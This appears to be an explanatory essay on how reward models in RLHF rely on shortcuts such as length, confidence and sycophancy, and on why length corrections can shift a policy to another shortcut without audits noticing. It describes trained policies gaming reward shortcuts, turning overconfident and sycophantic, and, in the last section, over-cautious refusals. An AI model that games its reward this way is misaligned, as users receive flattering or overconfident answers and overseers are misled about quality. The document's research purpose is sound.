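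Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly distinguished complete solutions from incomplete ones. They are right that "good reasoning" was the wrong name, but completeness may not be the main explanation. The 0.70 has an uncertainty of ±0.20, and the word classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed digits and phrases about the final answer. The remaining difference could be topic, if some kinds of problem are easier to solve. Comparing finished attempts of similar length at the same problem would control for both completeness and topic.

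An attempt that stops before reaching an answer is a worse solution, so it should usually get a lower reward. So the reward may not have been at fault. But something can go with a high reward without being good reasoning.

### Scoring answers without the question

Gururangan and colleagues showed that one sentence of a pair was often enough to predict the label. The equivalent test for a reward model is to hide the user's prompt. Whether an answer is helpful depends on the prompt, so a model that ranks answers just as well without it may not be judging helpfulness.

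Mao, Xu and colleagues explain in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) that Bradley–Terry training only has to increase the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Because different prompts usually come with different responses, a model can do this without using the prompt. They replaced the prompts with random ones from the same dataset and found that one leading reward model's gaps still centred on their original values. They call the part of a score that depends only on the response the "prompt-free reward".

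Suppose a model trained on responses without their prompts picks the preferred response in 65% of new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Length or the writer's style could explain this, but so could legitimate evidence of quality. A response full of spelling mistakes is worse whatever the question was, and a reader can guess the question from a response like "The capital of Peru is Lima". The 65% is therefore best treated as a baseline for models that also see the prompts. If such a model does no better, its score is no evidence that it judges whether an answer fits the request.

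Removing the prompt from an existing reward model is a different test. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, did this with models trained to recognise correct mathematical solutions, not helpful answers. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. These are the average percentages of correct answers on four tests:

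| Solutions per problem and reward model | No selection | Question shown | Question removed | Wrong question shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| 16, Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| 8, Llama outcome model | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| 8, Llama process model | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the reward models kept most of their advantage over no selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent and make little use of the problem. But showing the wrong question hurt results much more than showing none, and the two Llama reward models then did worse than no selection. So the models did use a question when they were given one. When it was missing, the solution's working probably restated enough of the problem to make up for it.

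Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, got a different result with helpfulness ratings when they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." For each prompt, they compared a model's average score for the responses with people's average rating of them. The correlation was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts, depending on the model, and between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction. Without the original prompts, the models' scores therefore seemed to be a poor guide to which requests had received good responses.

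That doesn't show whether the models needed the prompt to choose between two responses to the same request, because a prompt can shift both scores equally. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also warn that the fixed instruction may produce inputs unlike those the models were trained on.

A test with real prompts would avoid that problem. A researcher could write one explanation of photosynthesis in simple words and another with chemical equations, then show both under two prompts, one from the parent of a six-year-old and one from a chemistry student. Each explanation is the better answer to one of the prompts, so a reward model that ignores the prompt gets exactly half of the choices right, however much it favours length or jargon. People would probably also agree more on these choices than on which explanation is more helpful in general.

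## Why removing one shortcut from a reward model can fail unnoticed

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers can try to remove that preference, but the trained policy may then stop exploiting length and exploit another shortcut more. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that the usual checks can't detect it.

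### Subtracting the effect of length

Researchers usually fit and check a correction on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and responses. They measure features of each response, such as its length and how confident it sounds, and find the weights that best predict the reward model's scores from those features. They then subtract the part due to length:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − g·L(x, y),

where R is the original score for response y to prompt x, L is the response's length, and g is the estimated weight of length.

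Repeating the calculation on the same audit set now gives length a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. This follows from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence that the correction will work on other responses. During training, the policy writes its own responses and is pushed towards those with high corrected scores.

The weight estimated on the audit set may be wrong for new responses. Suppose a reward model adds a point per 100 words up to 300 words and nothing after that. If every answer in the audit set has between 100 and 300 words, the correction subtracts a point per 100 words, which exactly removes the length bonus for those answers. But a 500-word answer now scores two points less than an equally good 300-word one. In a simulation by Lamparth and colleagues with a similarly curved reward, changing only the average of one feature in the audit set turned a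 0.14 gain in quality into a 0.10 loss.

### An example with two shortcuts

A correction can also cause problems even when its weight is right everywhere. Suppose a reward model's score is length plus confidence, both measured in standard deviations. The two are unrelated in the audit set, so length has a weight of 1, and subtracting length leaves a score that depends only on confidence.

Training begins from a starting policy and penalises departures from it. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

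its probability under the starting policy × exp(score/β).

Suppose the starting policy tends to hedge in its long answers, so that length and confidence correlate −0.5 in its responses. If both follow bell curves and β is 1, training moves the average of each feature by its own weight plus −0.5 times the other feature's weight:

| Reward used in training | Change in length | Change in confidence |
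|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Corrected | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The correction makes answers shorter, as intended, but doubles the rise in confidence. The weight of confidence was 1 both before and after the correction. Rewarding length had held confidence down because long answers hedge, and the correction removed that effect. The audit set can't reveal this because length and confidence are unrelated there.

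### What can happen after a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the two policies differ in true reward, meaning how good the responses really are, and whether they differ in the average level of any other shortcut.

| True reward | Other shortcuts unchanged | Another shortcut changed |
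|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Harmless shift to another shortcut |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful shift to another shortcut |

Overcorrection can mean that researchers subtracted too much, or that the feature carried real information about quality. To find out which, they can subtract a quarter or half of the estimated effect and train again. If a smaller correction improves the true reward, the original one was too strong.

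### Why no audit score can separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the audit set can always distinguish between success, a shift to another shortcut and overcorrection. This applies to ranking accuracy, win rates and any combination of such scores, even if the researchers know the true reward of every response in the set.

The proof keeps the audit set, reward model and correction fixed and changes only the starting policy. To adapt it to the example, let the true reward be accuracy and let the reward model's score be length plus confidence plus accuracy. All three are unrelated in the audit set. In the starting policy's responses, length may correlate with the other two, with these results after the correction:

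| Length and confidence | Length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful shift |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every audit score is the same in all four rows, because nothing in the audit set has changed.

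The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, while this table uses −0.5. With the positive correlation, the second shortcut becomes less common after the correction, but Lamparth and colleagues count this as a shift because their definition includes changes in either direction. That is an odd use of "substitution", since the policy exploits both shortcuts less. Reversing the sign fixes the example without affecting the theorem.

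The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because the outcome depends on the starting policy and the audit set contains no information about that policy. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the audit set consists of the starting policy's own responses. In that case, researchers who know β could weight each response by exp(score/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do.

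This estimate can be poor. Suppose one response in 10,000 from the starting policy uses a trick that raises its score by 10β. Training multiplies the odds of the trick by about 22,000, so it would appear in about 69% of the trained policy's responses. But an audit set of 1,000 responses from the starting policy would have a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

The theorem shows that audit scores can't settle every case, but they can still help a developer choose between reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well the resulting policies performed.

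Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the penalty weight β. Corrections often change the spread of scores, so a policy may behave differently only because the reward has become weaker or stronger relative to the penalty.

### What testing the policy requires

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that researchers can identify the outcome if they know the average true reward and the average of every other shortcut, for both the policy trained on the original reward and the one trained on the corrected reward. This is almost true by definition, since those averages define the outcomes, but it is useful because it specifies what to measure.

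Researchers can save compute by comparing versions of a reward model without training a policy. They generate many responses to each prompt, select the one each version scores highest, and compare the selected responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

### Penalising length in a real policy

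To look for a shift in practice, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, for 600 steps using rewards from a larger model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in a response, and ran each penalty setting with four random seeds.

They then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia question, they asked for an answer and the probability that it was right.

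| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the stronger penalty, the policy wrote shorter answers, claimed more confidence and was right much less often on open questions. Its confidence also predicted correctness less well (AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.65). Training without the penalty caused none of this damage, so the penalty must be responsible. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty worked.

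The policy may have shifted to confidence as a new shortcut, but this is less clear. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from falling accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which reward models favoured confident answers, but they didn't test whether this one favoured confidence in the policy's own responses. They also didn't test whether the policy had begun refusing to answer.

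Ordinary training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and the penalty of 4 more than reversed that. At that strength, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Clear damage appeared at the penalty of 8, which was severe enough to make answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. Even then, the four runs varied widely, with a 95% interval for accuracy on open questions of 29% to 52%.

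The experiment shows that a strong length penalty can do hidden harm. It doesn't test the correction in the formula above, because Lamparth and colleagues chose the penalties themselves instead of estimating them from an audit set.

### Two published corrections under selection

Two published corrections were tested more directly by generating 64 responses to each prompt and having five reward models choose among them. One correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests, this reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all the responses were pooled.

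But a reward model chooses between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average correlation, again ignoring sign, rose slightly from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the five reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

Correcting a reward model for length can fail unnoticed when different prompts call for answers of different lengths. Suppose recipes are about 300 words long and score 6, trivia answers are about 50 words long and score 1, and length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. Across all the answers, the score rises by about 2 points per 100 words. Subtracting this trend removes the overall correlation, but it also makes a 250-word recipe score about 2 points higher than an equally good 350-word one. The pneumonia network's combined AUC was similarly misleading because it mixed comparisons within hospitals with comparisons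 between them.

The correction had small, mixed effects on response quality. A judge compared responses chosen with and without the correction, adjusting for length. Responses chosen with it were slightly worse for two reward models, slightly better for two, and not clearly different for the fifth. On a set of school mathematics problems, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with the correction.

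The second correction comes from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which found that five strong reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence despite earlier repairs. The correction removes the difference between a reward model's internal activity on long and short answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, this reduced the correlation between length and reward within prompts for all five models and improved the chosen responses for four. For the fifth, the corrected model won only 46.2% of comparisons, a bigger loss than the first correction caused for any model.

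These results are good evidence that a pooled correlation is the wrong check. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because anyone with an audit set containing several responses to each prompt could have calculated the correlation within prompts. Three of the paper's authors also helped develop the better-performing correction, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Thirty published corrections

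Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models or in related training methods. None reported enough evidence to show that the correction had succeeded by the reviewers' definition.

- In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the new tests just described.
- Twelve reported that the corrected policy was better, but did not measure all the other shortcuts that it might have used.
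- Thirteen either didn't measure the quality of a policy's responses or didn't isolate the effect of the correction.

None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's own responses, although a length penalty discourages hedging.

Many of the twelve corrections may have worked, although their success was not established. Wang and colleagues proposed one of them in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, which defined invariance to length. They group training responses by length and penalise the reward model when its scores are distributed differently across the groups. They concede that a model could satisfy this condition without being invariant to length. According to the review, the method produced better policies on two collections of reviews, but nobody checked what else had changed.

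A developer could instead correct several biases at once. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* criticises earlier methods for targeting one bias or only simple linear relationships, and proposes a broader correction. That leaves fewer shortcuts, but the policy can still move to one the correction doesn't cover, and the audit set still can't show whether it has.

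### Success by whose standard

All these outcomes depend on what is chosen as the true reward. Accuracy is a reasonable choice for trivia questions, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who asked. Helpfulness is harder to use as the true reward, because raters may mean different things by it.

Suppose a length penalty removes explanations, which improves answers by 0.3 points for experts and worsens them by 0.3 for beginners. The average rises by 0.06 if 60% of users are experts but falls by 0.06 if 40% are, so the same correction can succeed or fail with the same policy and responses.

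More ratings wouldn't resolve such a difference. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses about mental health using the same criteria. The reliability of a single rating was only 0.09 to 0.30. According to interviews, the psychiatrists disagreed because their clinical approaches were incompatible, not because they were careless. Averaging their ratings would produce a compromise that all three might reject as the true reward.

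The classification allows for different annotators when researchers estimate a bias, but it assumes a single true reward when they judge the result. The impossibility theorem holds without that assumption. It applies separately to the experts' standard and the beginners' standard, so an audit set can't guarantee success by either. But researchers have to choose a standard before they can use the policy test to call a correction successful. For a target like helpfulness, reporting the change for each group would be more informative, as would replacing the target with narrower ones such as factual accuracy.

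### How the list of features changes the verdict

The outcome also depends on which features researchers track. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in sycophancy, which they measured by how often the policy changed its answer after a user questioned it. If they had tracked only length and sycophancy, the same runs would have counted as overcorrection. They acknowledge that a good result can show only that none of the measured features shifted.

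Testing more features helps, but it also produces more false alarms. If researchers run independent tests on 20 unaffected features at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed.

The list of measured shortcuts also affects the correction. Suppose length and confidence each add 1 to the score and correlate −0.5 in the audit set. Researchers who measure both will estimate a weight of 1 for length, but those who measure only length will estimate 0.5, because longer answers tend to sound less confident, which lowers their score.

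Researchers must also decide which features are shortcuts. By the paper's definition, a feature is a shortcut only if it gives no information about the true reward once the prompt and the other tracked features are known. Confidence may not meet this definition, because without a length penalty, the policy's stated confidence predicted whether its answers were right, with an AUC of 0.72. Some or all of that may come from the difference between easy and hard questions. But if confidence also helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, the main experiment would be a case of overcorrection by the paper's definition.

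A feature with a single name, such as sycophancy, may be more than one thing. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. But when the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, siding with the writer was not reliably linked to length. The two measures of sycophancy agreed on only 72% of responses. A length penalty might therefore make models endorse the writer's behaviour more often without changing their verdicts. The policy experiment did not measure either kind of sycophancy.

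No independent group seems to have repeated that experiment. The closest earlier evidence comes from Miao and colleagues, who used the same kind of length penalty with different models. Quality still declined late in training. They attributed this to over-cautious refusals, but didn't compare those with refusals from a policy trained without the penalty. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy examined the Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used. It rewarded 10 of 17 suspect features that a language-model judge disliked, including invented quotations and triple spaces between words. The policy therefore had other shortcuts available, but the audit didn't cover confidence. A direct test would compare the penalised policy's answers to one question, matched for length and accuracy, to see whether the reward model scores the more confident ones higher.
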